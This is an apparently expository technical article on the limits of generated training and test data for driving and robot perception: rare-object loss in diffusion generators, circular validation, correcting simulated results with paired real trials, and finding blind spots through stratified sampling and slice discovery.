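A generator can also fail on rare objects. When asked for an excavator, it may produce a more common vehicle or a copy of one of the few excavators in its training data. Detectors trained on these images then improve little on rare objects, which are the ones developers most want generated data for. Researchers call the many rare categories in a dataset its "long tail".

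### Why generators drift toward common objects

Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, measured this drift in Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and used a separate classifier to check whether each image showed the intended class. They also counted how often each class name appeared in the captions of the generator's training images. For the rarest quarter of the classes, the classifier recognised only about half of the images. These classes each had fewer than 10,000 training images, but many had thousands, so a generator can draw an object badly even with that many examples.

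An object's rarity relative to others matters too. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and Welfert, 2025) found that a diffusion model's internal representations of rare classes overlap with those of common classes, so its images of rare classes borrow features from common ones. The imbalance between classes contributed to this, as did the small number of examples. If driving generators behave the same way, adding a million clips of ordinary cars to the training data could make a generated rare vehicle look more like a car.

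Captions are another weak point because a text encoder learns a word from the captions that contain it, so it may represent a rare word poorly. An ambiguous word also tends to produce images of its more popular meaning. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, found that "drake" produced pictures of the musician instead of the duck. When they trained a classifier only on generated images, clarifying 105 of the 1,000 class names raised its accuracy on real photographs from 23.0% to 26.3%.

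Small objects can also disappear in compression. If the autoencoder shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8, a traffic cone 16 pixels wide and 24 pixels high covers only two by three cells of the latent. Those six cells have to record the cone's shape and colour as well as the road behind it. Encoding real images of cones and decoding them again shows how much of the loss comes from compression alone.

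Filters can remove many of the rare objects that a generator draws. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 generated clips contain a rare object, and a quality filter rejects 60 of those and 240 of the others. The filter discards only 3% of all clips but 60% of the rare ones. Samuel and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses real example images to steer generation and to filter the results. The method lowered coverage of the real images from 0.37 to 0.28, though the test did not separate the filter's effect from the steering's.

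### What classifier-free guidance does

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the most common form of guidance. At each denoising step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the condition and once without it, and the program combines the two estimates:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, t, y) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

As before, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level *t*, and *y* is the condition, such as a caption. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty condition, so ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) is the estimate without a caption. The difference in square brackets is the change the caption makes to the estimate. The guidance strength *w* multiplies that change, and ε̂ is the combined estimate the program uses to denoise the latent. At *w* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary conditional estimate, and above 1 it exaggerates the caption's effect. Some papers report *w*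 − 1 instead, so a strength of 0.8 in one paper can correspond to 1.8 in another.

An idealised example shows how this could suppress a rare variety. Suppose that 5% of the wheelchairs in the training data are handcycles, which the rider propels with hand cranks. If sampling squares the probability of each variety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, the share of handcycles becomes

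0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.0025 / 0.905 ≈ 0.3%

A set of 10,000 generated wheelchair users would then include about 28 handcycles instead of 500.

Real guidance only approximates this sharpening. A closer description, which *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) uses in a similar form, weights each image *x* by how well it fits the caption:

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^w

Under this formula, a variety loses share only if its images fit the caption less well than the common ones. Suppose p(y | x) is 0.9 for an ordinary wheelchair and 0.3 for a handcycle, because many captions call it a bicycle. At *w* = 2, the share of handcycles falls from 5% to 1.7%. If both varieties fit the caption equally well, the share stays at 5%.

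Even the second formula is inexact. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives counterexamples in which guided sampling doesn't produce the distribution the formula predicts. The developer therefore has to measure the loss of rare objects by generating the same scenes at several guidance strengths and counting the rare objects in each set.

Guidance can have a large effect on training data. Marwood and colleagues lowered it from Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 to 2.5, and their classifier's accuracy on real photographs rose from 26.3% to 43.4%. At 1.0, however, many images were incoherent and accuracy was much lower. These figures are averages over 1,000 classes for an old generator, and they don't show whether rare varieties reappeared. Ho and Salimans warned that losing variety could be harmful when part of the data is underrepresented.

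### Methods that recover rare classes

In *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (2023), Qin, Zheng and colleagues trained generators on tiny pictures in 100 classes. The most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and the rarest classes had only about five images each. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) shows that an ordinary diffusion model trained on such data tends to produce near-copies of those few images.

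Training on the rare images more often seems the obvious remedy, but it made the results worse. The Fréchet distance between generated and real images, which is lower for a better match, rose from 7.38 to 10.50. Qin and colleagues instead added a term to the training loss. In simplified form, the loss is

L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² + τt · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, t, y′)‖²

where x_t is the noisy image, *y′* is a randomly chosen class and τ is a small weight. The second term pulls the estimates for different classes together, so that rare classes can use structure learned from common ones. This lowered the distance to 6.26.

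They also trained classifiers and tested them on real images, with equal numbers per class. Recall, the share of each class that the classifier recognised, was 0.39 with the unbalanced real images alone. Adding 50,000 images from the ordinary generator raised it to 0.44, and adding the same number from the new one raised it to 0.47. A classifier trained on the full, balanced set of real images reached 0.67, so the generated images gave less than a third of the improvement that the missing real images would have given.

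Rodriguez and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach, training the network to keep its representations of different classes apart. They too report better and more varied images of rare classes. Perhaps sharing structure such as lighting helps a rare class, while borrowing another class's distinctive features harms it. A reviewer can look for harmful borrowing in generated street scenes, such as an excavator with the wheels and cab of a delivery truck.

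Both methods change how the generator is trained, which a developer using someone else's model may not be able to do. SeedSelect, a method from Samuel and colleagues, leaves the generator unchanged. It generates an image, measures how far it is from a few real reference images, and adjusts the random noise the image started from to reduce the difference. For ImageNet classes with fewer than 10,000 training images, human raters preferred SeedSelect's image 69% of the time, preferred one from a fine-tuned generator 16% of the time, and otherwise chose neither. SeedSelect's coverage was 0.36, close to the original generator's 0.37.

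SeedSelect's results show that a generator may be able to draw an object it rarely produces by default. The method needs real images, usually three to five, though the experiments used up to 50 per class. It also fails for objects with only a handful of training examples. Another method, R2F, needs no reference images. It uses a language model to find a more common concept related to the rare one, then guides generation with both. *ADAPT* (2026) reports that R2F's results vary considerably because the language model's answers vary.

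### Equal training time and Dream4Drive

Developers can tell whether generated driving data helps only if they train the detectors they compare for the same number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that earlier studies usually did not do this. Those studies trained one detector on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with a detector trained only on the real data for half as many epochs.

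On the public driving dataset nuScenes, detectors trained only on real data scored a mean AP of 34.5 with standard training and 38.4 with twice the epochs. Detectors that also used generated data from two earlier systems, Panacea and SubjectDrive, scored 37.1 and 38.1 with twice the epochs. That is 1.3 and 0.3 points worse than real data alone with equally long training. They show gains, of 2.6 and 3.6 points, only against the standard baseline, which trained for half as many epochs.

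Dream4Drive, a system by Zeng, Wu and colleagues, inserts new objects into recorded scenes. It renders a 3D model of the object at a chosen position, and a fine-tuned world model then redraws the video so that lighting, shadows and reflections match. For each of ten object classes, the researchers used one 3D model and seven scenes, which produced 70 videos. They took six frames from each video, which gave 420 samples, about 1.5% of the number of real samples.

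With twice the epochs, these samples raised mean AP only from 38.4 to 38.7. The gains were larger at a higher image resolution, at 4.6 points with standard training and 1.4 points with either two or three times the epochs. Much of the advantage therefore disappeared when the detector trained longer on the real data.

Most of the gain with standard training did not depend on the generator. Pasting the rendered object into the video without redrawing it raised mean AP from 36.1 to 40.1, and redrawing it raised mean AP to 40.7. With three times as many epochs, pasting alone did not improve mean AP, so the whole 1.4-point gain came from redrawing. Generating more data by inserting objects into 35 scenes instead of seven lowered the score from 44.5 to 43.6.

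The average also hid losses for individual classes. These are the AP scores at the higher resolution with three times the epochs:

| Class | Real data only | With inserted objects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 36.7 | 40.8 | +4.1 |
| Trailer | 15.4 | 19.0 | +3.6 |
| Construction vehicle | 13.2 | 16.4 | +3.2 |
| Truck | 36.2 | 37.7 | +1.5 |
| Pedestrian | 48.8 | 50.1 | +1.3 |
| Car | 62.7 | 63.9 | +1.2 |
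| Motorcycle | 43.6 | 44.6 | +1.0 |
| Traffic cone | 65.6 | 65.4 | −0.2 |
| Barrier | 63.2 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| Bicycle | 45.4 | 43.9 | −1.5 |

The two weakest classes, trailers and construction vehicles, gained more than three points each. Bicycle detection got worse, even though the inserted objects included a bicycle. A developer who looked only at the mean would miss this decline.

The drop for bicycles may partly be chance. The bicycle score from real data alone rose from 40.0 to 45.4 between training for two and three times the standard number of epochs, so it can vary considerably. But with standard training, swapping in different 3D models changed no class's score by more than 0.7 points, which suggests a real loss. Repeated training runs would show how much of the drop is chance.

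Driving policies show a similar pattern. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated the missing side views for real front-camera recordings of rare events, then fine-tuned a policy and tested it in a simulator on 53 rare events, twice each. Adding the rare events with generated side views to 10,000 ordinary training examples raised the average driving score from 0.716 to 0.748. For events with uncommon vehicles, however, the score fell from 0.733 to 0.717, while real side views raised it to 0.758. Each category contains few events, so these differences are uncertain.

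### Whether broad pretraining supplies the missing objects

Waymo's argument that broad pretraining supplies what its fleet never recorded is persuasive for rare objects. The company's sample scenes include a lion, a Texas longhorn and a tumbleweed the size of a car, and the internet has far more video of lions than any fleet will record. *DiffuLT* (2024) offers indirect support. It trains its generator from scratch because a pretrained one would bring in outside information, which would make the comparison with other methods unfair but would benefit a developer.

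A few real clips may be enough to adapt a generator to a rare scenario. *M4World* describes a generator trained on regular driving that learned to produce a rare truck scenario from a few clips, along with text and images describing the truck.

The published evidence that rare objects look and move correctly consists mostly of selected examples. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows tigers and horses on the road, but its Fréchet scores are computed over nuScenes as a whole, so a generator could draw every tiger wrongly without changing them.

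The evidence is better for unusual uses of everyday objects. In *TAILOR*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked video generators to show 80 tasks with the usual tool, with an unusual tool that would work, and with one that would not. One task was to drive in a nail with a hammer or a hardcover book. Human raters checked whether the interaction and its result were right. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 72% with usual tools and 49% with unusual ones that would work, and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 80% and 47%. Describing the correct result in the prompt did not close the gap, and the videos often showed familiar actions instead.

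These tests involve tools rather than traffic, and newer generators may do better. They suggest that a generator may draw a walking elephant well, since many videos show one, but get its reaction to an approaching car wrong. Similarly, it may draw furniture well but get wrong how it slides off a truck. Comparing the generated object's size, speed and gait with real footage would partly test this, and staged tests with real furniture could show how it falls.

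### Counting, inspecting and testing

The developer can first count objects in the generated clips with an independent detector, one that was not used to make the clips or their labels and was not trained on the generator's output. The count needs correcting because a detector may miss generated objects that a person would recognise. Zeng, Wu and colleagues tested a detector trained on real data and found that its mean AP fell from 36.1 on the nuScenes validation set to 24.4 on a generated copy of it.

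People should therefore inspect the clips meant to contain rare objects, including those in which the detector found nothing. Suppose a developer requests 500 clips with an excavator and the detector reports an excavator in 310 of them. Reviewers confirm 280 of these and find excavators in 60 of the other 190 clips. In 120 of the resulting 340 clips, the arm changes length or the tracks slide sideways. The other 220 look right but show only four designs of excavator, so the detector will learn much less variety than one would expect from 220 clips. Reviewers can check whether the generator copied these designs by comparing each one with the most similar training images.

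The last check compares recall for each class on real images between detectors trained with and without generated clips, as in the check for pedestrian groups. The two detectors should train for the same number of steps rather than epochs, because adding as many generated clips as real ones doubles the length of each epoch. Both should run at confidence thresholds that give the same rate of false detections.

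Suppose the test set has 80 real excavators, and a new detector raises recall from 60% to 65%, finding 52 of them instead of 48. It finds nine that the old detector missed but misses five that the old one found. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time, so the test does not show an improvement. The developer needs more real excavators in the test set, which may mean filming them at construction sites with the vehicle's own cameras.

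## Keeping test data independent of the generator

A generated test set can leave out the same cases as the generated training set. The developer of an excavator detector might still use both, because real excavators are slow to film. Validation becomes circular when both sets omit a case, since that case cannot lower the detector's score, however badly the detector handles it.

Let *q* be the share of real cases that the generator omits. The detector's miss rate on the road averages its rates on the covered and omitted cases, weighted by how common they are:

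real miss rate = (1 − q) · m_covered + q · m_omitted

A test set from the same generator as the training data contains only cases the generator covers, so at best it measures m_covered, the model's average score on those cases. If the generator omits a fraction q of real cases, and the model's average score on them is m_omitted, then its average score on all real cases differs from m_covered by q · (m_omitted − m_covered).

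Suppose the generator omits 0.5% of real cases, and the detector misses 1% of the covered cases and 60% of the omitted ones. The real miss rate is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 60%, or about 1.3%, but the rate measured on generated test data is 1%. The omitted cases account for about 23% of all real misses.

Enlarging the generated test set only makes the measured 1% miss rate more precise. If further generated training data halves the misses on covered cases, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, but the real rate falls only to 0.8%, and the omitted cases now cause 38% of the misses. It also helps little if the generator occasionally produces the omitted cases. If they make up 0.1% of the test set instead of their real share of 0.5%, the measured miss rate is 1.06%.

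The formula also assumes that generated versions of the covered cases are as hard to detect as real ones. They are often easier. For example, Adamkiewicz and colleagues' detectors scored far higher on images from their own generator than on photographs.

### What training and test data can share

Training and test sets are most obviously dependent when the same generator produces both, but two generators with different names can share a base model. The carmaker XPeng built *X-World 1.6* from Wan2.2 and kept the autoencoder frozen. Cosmos 3 also uses Wan2.2's video encoder, so training on clips from X-World 1.6 and testing on clips from Cosmos 3 does not make the two sets fully independent.

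Separately built generators can also learn from the same source data. The closest measured case is in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, where Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on ISIC, a public archive of skin images. They used it to make 81,600 melanoma images, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and skin type. They then tested three melanoma classifiers on these images and on real ones. Two of the classifiers had also learned from ISIC.

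The two tests gave the same result for whether each classifier found more melanomas in men or in women. But the gap between the best and worst groups was smaller on the generated images in eight of nine comparisons. For one classifier trained on ISIC, the gap between skin types was 13 percentage points on generated images and 34 on real ones. All three classifiers did worst on skin type IV in the generated images, but in the real images two did worst on type I and the other on type V. Chance may explain part of these differences, because the real set has few images of some groups, and small groups produce more extreme scores.

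Watanabe and colleagues conclude that such audits are most reliable when the generator and the classifier share a data distribution. This avoids penalising the classifier for an unfamiliar image style, but a group missing from the shared data would be missing from both the training and test sets.

Using the same automatic labeller for training and test data can leave the same gap in both, even when the images are independent. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely recognised light fog at night, so it would leave most such frames out of both a foggy training set and a foggy test slice. XPeng built an automatic judge of generated video by training the same model on human annotations. In 28 scenes where people preferred one of two versions, the trained judge agreed with them 20 times, while always choosing the newer version would have matched their choice 17 times.

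Judges matter even more for policies, because most learned simulators return only video, and another model usually has to watch it and decide whether the policy succeeded. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *From Generation to Simulation* that only 6 of 163 papers presenting world models offered a way to query objects' states or physical parameters during a simulation.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used GPT-4o to judge success and reported that it rarely mistook failures for successes. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports less reassuring results for a judge tested on 48 real robot episodes, half of them failures. The judge labeled six of the failures as successes and made no other errors. At that rate, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would score 40%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score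 85%. *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes the majority of five verdicts, which reduces random variation but cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time.

### Simulators that both train and test policies

Learned simulators are now commonly used for both training and testing. XPeng describes its simulator as "One System, Two Uses". The company has run the training workflow from end to end, and its road testers report better driving, but it gives no measurements from the road.

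*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, from November 2026, describes a driving policy that Xiaomi trained by reinforcement learning inside its world model and then tested in the same world model on 1,000 separate scenes. The policy collided in 0.4% of them, compared with 1.2% for the better of two baselines. Although the test scenes were new to the policy, it had trained in this simulator and the baselines had not. Policies can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the simulator.

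Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) separated the two uses more fully in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. They trained policies on demonstrations that people recorded by controlling a robot inside the learned simulator, then tested the policies outside it, mostly on real robots. One type of policy scored 87.9% after training on simulated demonstrations and 90.3% after training on the same number of real ones. Another, π0.5, scored 73.1% and 88.8%.

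The researchers also ran policies both in the simulator and on real robots, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly. The simulator's scores were slightly too high on three of the four tasks. However, these policies had all learned from real data, and the 20 starting set-ups per task came from the simulator's training distribution. The agreement may not hold for policies trained in the simulator or for unfamiliar set-ups.

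### Ranking policies correctly

A simulator can get the absolute failure rate wrong and still rank policies correctly, and a correct ranking is often sufficient for choosing which version to try next on the road. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes correct ranking the main target for evaluators and measures it by the correlation between real and simulated success rates across policies.

Xiaomi compared six versions of its driving policy and found that their ranking in simulation matched their ranking in road tests. The reported correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late deceleration. Xiaomi doesn't explain the negative signs, but they would fit a matching ranking if, for example, one axis were a score and the other a failure rate.

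Six points give a very uncertain correlation. The standard way to calculate its range is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.88 and n = 6, *z* is 1.38 and its standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.24 to 2.51, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.24 to 0.99. For 0.84 the range is 0.09 to 0.98. Thirty independent versions with a correlation of 0.88 would narrow it to between 0.76 and 0.94.

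The matching order is stronger evidence than these intervals suggest. If all six places matched, a random ranking would have had only a 1 in 720 chance of doing the same. The ranking from Xiaomi's simulator therefore probably reflects real differences between these versions, but the match does not show that the simulator can separate two versions of similar quality or rank a very different policy.

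In early results from Quevedo and colleagues, a world model ranked policies in the same order as a conventional software simulator. But it undervalued actions like those in its training data and overvalued unfamiliar ones, which could bias its rankings towards a new policy over a familiar one. The later version, WorldGym, reports a correlation of 0.78 with success on real robots. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states.

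Results may not carry over between tasks. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares six world models on two jobs for a real humanoid robot, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Which model evaluated policies most accurately depended on the job and the metric. One model's error in identifying the stage at which policies failed was 0.83 for sweeping and 0.40 for collecting clothes.

A high correlation can also hide a large bias. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and real success rates over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 for a version of Cosmos 3. ProWorld reached 0.93 even without failures in its training data, but on its fitted line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% scored about 26%. Adding failures lowered that score to 19% but barely changed the correlation.

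*WorldEval* (2025), which draws on more than 1,000 real trials, adds a second measure, mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest real performance gap among those pairs. It then averages these gaps across all policies. Swapping a good policy with a bad one therefore raises the measure much more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

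XPeng compared the path a policy plans from generated video with the path it plans from the matching real video. The average distance between the endpoints was 20.9% smaller with version 1.6 of the simulator than with version 1.0. Reviewers also judged how faithfully each version reproduced known driving failures. Version 1.6 was better in 19% of cases, similar in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. Both results only compare the two versions, so they do not show how often either one reproduces a failure correctly.

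Test data that omits some cases can rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose detector A misses 1% of the cases the generator covers and 60% of those it omits, while detector B misses 1.1% and 10%. A does better on the generated test. But if the omitted cases make up about 0.5% of cases on the road, A misses 1.3% of all cases there and B misses 1.1%.

### Correcting simulated results with paired real trials

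A few real trials can correct the average of many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to do this. In its simplest form, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a large number of situations independently from the conditions in which the robot will work.
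2. Choose *n* of them at random, and run the policy in each one both in reality and in a matching simulation.
3. Run the policy only in simulation for the remaining *N*.
4. Subtract the simulated score from the real score in each pair, and average the differences.
5. Add this correction to the average score from the *N* other simulations.

If Y_i is the real score and f_i the simulated score in situation *i*, the estimate is

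(1/n) · Σ_paired (Y_i − f_i) + (1/N) · Σ_other f_i

The simulator's average error cancels, because it enters the two terms with opposite signs.

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulations, and another 100 paired trials give these results:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 77 | 12 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 10 |

The robot succeeded in 78 of the 100 real trials and 89 of the matching simulations, so the correction is −11 points and the estimate is 79%. By the usual approximation, its 95% interval is about plus or minus 7 points. The real trials alone would give 78%, plus or minus 8 points. Without simulation, it would take about 135 real trials to narrow the interval to 7 points.

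This saving of roughly a quarter is close to the 20–25% that Badithela and colleagues report, though they used a physics-based simulator instead of a learned one. Their intervals are valid for any number of trials and require only that scores stay within fixed limits. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a version of the method that calculates separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average, then adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. For a 95% combined interval, it assigns about 4.5 percentage points of the 5% error allowance to the correction, because the correction is based on far fewer trials.

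The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. If simulated and real results disagree too often, the differences vary as much as the real results do, and the simulations add nothing. Badithela and colleagues include such a case.

The method also requires every situation to come from the real conditions of use, including situations that the developer only simulates. If the generator invents those situations, its omissions re-enter the estimate through the second term. The same happens if engineers discard real situations that they cannot recreate. They can instead give every such situation the same fixed simulated score, in both the paired and the unpaired set. The method remains valid with any fixed scoring rule, although a poor rule widens the interval.

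Even when a correction is valid, the pairs used to compute it may include no example of a rare case that the generator omits. If the generator omits 0.5% of cases, 100 random pairs have a 61% chance of including none of them. The interval is wide partly because of this uncertainty. Without simulation, a developer would need about 22,000 real objects to measure a miss rate of 1.3% to within 0.15 percentage points. Pairing reduces that number only if the simulator predicts which objects the detector will miss.

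### When a simulated verdict counts as evidence

In July 2026, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, proposed a test for whether a world model's verdict on a policy is admissible in a safety argument. The proposal has five levels, and a world model must pass each one before it can claim the next:

| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic | Scores for image and motion quality |
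| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results | Comparison of the generated motion with the commanded action |
| L2 | Reactions are valid within declared conditions and for a limited time | The declared conditions and time limit, with detection and refusal of inputs outside them |
| L3 | Testers can trace a failure to the simulator or the policy | Signs that identify failures outside the conditions, and a method for attributing them |
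| L4 | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation within the declared conditions |

The verdict counts as assurance evidence only at L4. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving world models, Vista and Epona, against the lower levels, using 400 clips. Vista's video was slightly closer to real footage, with a Fréchet distance of 151 compared with Epona's 159. But Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of clips, while Epona did so in 54%. Vista's average path error stayed within half a lane for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's did for 3.2 seconds. Realism was therefore a poor guide to which model followed the policy's actions. Both models passed L1, but the researchers tested only the time limit from L2, and measured it against the commands rather than real vehicle motion.

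A gap shared by the simulator and the policy is harder to detect. Suppose the generator never draws handcycles, and the developer used its output to train the detector that the policy relies on. L0 and L1, which cover realism and response to actions, do not reveal the gap. At L2, a simulation that starts from a real frame with a handcycle might trigger a refusal. But if the generator composes the scene itself, no handcycle appears, so nothing triggers a refusal. L3 helps only if the real failure records include a handcycle.

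The correlation at L4 can be perfect despite the gap. If handcycles are 0.5% of real cases and every version of the detector misses 60% of them, each version's real miss rate is 0.995 times its simulated rate plus 0.3 points. The correlation is then 1, even though every simulated rate is too low.

Oefinger and colleagues present the levels as an initial proposal and have not shown that they are sufficient. They also note that reliable, general methods for the refusals at L2 do not yet exist. A developer could strengthen L2 by running the refusal check on real recordings collected independently of the generator, which would give a rough estimate of *q*. At L4, the developer could report both the correlation and a failure rate corrected with paired trials. The proposal sets no condition on the policy's training data. The real comparison should therefore include policies trained on the same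 generator, since these are most likely to share its gaps.

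## Finding unknown blind spots with real test data

Real recordings reveal a generator's omissions only if they contain the omitted cases, which are rare in ordinary driving. To improve their chances of finding these omissions, developers can use stratified sampling, in which they list the gaps they suspect and collect real examples of each. They can also use slice discovery, in which software groups a detector's errors by similarity and can suggest gaps that nobody had listed.

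### Sampling suspected gaps on purpose

The developer divides the real cases into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and decides how many to collect from each. One stratum should be a random sample of everything not on the list, because the list is never complete. A test of a pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Stratum | Share on the road | People tested | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
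| Wheelchair users | 0.5% | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Other pedestrians at night | 9.5% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All other pedestrians | 90% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The detector missed 360 of the 2,300 people, or 15.7%, but this figure overstates its miss rate on the road because the test contains far too many difficult cases. To correct it, the developer weights each stratum's miss rate m_h by its share on the road W_h:

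overall miss rate = Σ_h W_h · m_h

This gives an overall miss rate of 5.7%, with a 95% range of about plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,300 people would estimate the overall rate slightly better, to within 0.9 points. But it would include only about 12 wheelchair users, so it would estimate their miss rate only to within 28 points. The stratified test includes 300, which narrows this to under 6 points.

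The shares must come from drives that nobody selected for interesting content. If engineers use the detector under test to search their recordings for rare cases, they will find the wheelchair users it already recognises, and the measured miss rate will be too low. They can avoid this by having people review randomly chosen drives, or by inviting wheelchair users to take part in staged recordings.

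### How many real cases are enough

If a detector's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it finds all of *n* independent cases is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 cases and no misses, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

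Comparing two groups requires more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090 people per group. Telling 20% from 40% takes only about 80.

These formulas assume independent cases, and frames from one video are not independent. If a man in a dark coat crosses the road in 30 frames, his coat, the light and the background barely change. A detector that misses him in one frame will probably miss him in the next. When each person appears in *k* frames and the results for those frames have a correlation of ρ, the number of frames overstates the amount of evidence by a factor of

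1 + (k − 1) · ρ

With 30 frames per person and a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 27, so 300 frames of ten people provide about as much information as 11 independent cases. If the detector misses none of the ten people, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

The developer should therefore count people instead of frames, for example by scoring each person once at a fixed distance from the vehicle. People recorded on the same drive also share a street, a camera and the weather. To account for this, the developer can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole drives and recording how much the miss rate varies.

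### Grouping errors with Domino

Slice discovery starts with a detector's results on a labelled test set. The software converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It then looks for clusters with many errors and describes each cluster in words. Finally, the developer tests the description on new data.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced an influential early version for image classifiers. Domino uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, which places images and phrases in the same embedding space. It finds the clusters by maximising

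Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

where S_j is a cluster, z_i the embedding of image *i*, y_i its true label and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. A larger γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to appearance. To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class in it, and picks the phrase that best matches the remainder.

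In tests on 1,235 settings, each with a known weak slice, Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The settings used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. For photographs with a rare slice, Domino's top phrase named the slice correctly 35% of the time. These rare slices made up 1 to 10% of a class in the training data, and many inherited blind spots are rarer than that.

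Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for errors and similarity together. Their method gives each image a weight w_i between 0 and 1, limits the total weight, and maximises

Σ_i w_i · l_i + λ · Σ_i Σ_j w_i · w_j · q_ij

where l_i is the model's loss on image *i*, and q_ij is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. On rare slices in Domino's benchmark, 61% of the top ten images belonged to the true slice, compared with 53% for Domino. The method needs only a loss for each image, so the researchers could also apply it to an object detector for driving.

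### Finding slices in detection errors

When a detector misses one of twenty cars in a street scene, an embedding of the whole scene does little to explain why. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for object detectors, therefore embeds each detection separately. It combines an embedding of the object with one of a region twice as large, then clusters the false detections and the misses. A vision-language model answers questions about each error, and a language model uses the answers to explain the cluster.

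Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and automated driving tried VISLIX on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs, using everyday photographs. For the car detector, VISLIX grouped 186 false detections and 209 misses into 13 slices. In one slice, the detector often mistook motorcycles for cars, and only 12% of its detections were correct.

One expert suspected that snow was a problem and searched the errors for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting slice had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. It contained five false detections and eight misses, so these scores imply only three correct detections. With three of 11 cars found, the 95% range for recall runs from 6% to 61%. The search also covers only errors, and the software adds correct detections afterwards if their embeddings are close enough. The low recall is a reason to collect more images of cars in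 snow, but because of these limitations it is not an estimate of how often the detector finds them.

The explanations were sometimes wrong. For a slice of very small chairs, the model's explanation was that the detector had confused fabric or wigs with chairs. The experts also traced some apparent errors to bad labels, which the developer should correct before retraining.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order and start with descriptions. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". It proposes more after reading descriptions of regions in the test images. For each object, a vision-language model then answers whether the condition applies, and the software turns its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score:

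c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as *c* rises.

To test the method, experts defined 21 error slices for object detection in about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the driving dataset KITTI. On average, 73% of the top ten objects the method returned belonged to the true slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. The method handled relationships better than tags do, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person or dumpsters that look like trucks. However, the benchmark replaces the detectors' predictions outside the defined slices with correct answers, which removes the unrelated errors a developer would have to sort through, so the method may do less well in practice.

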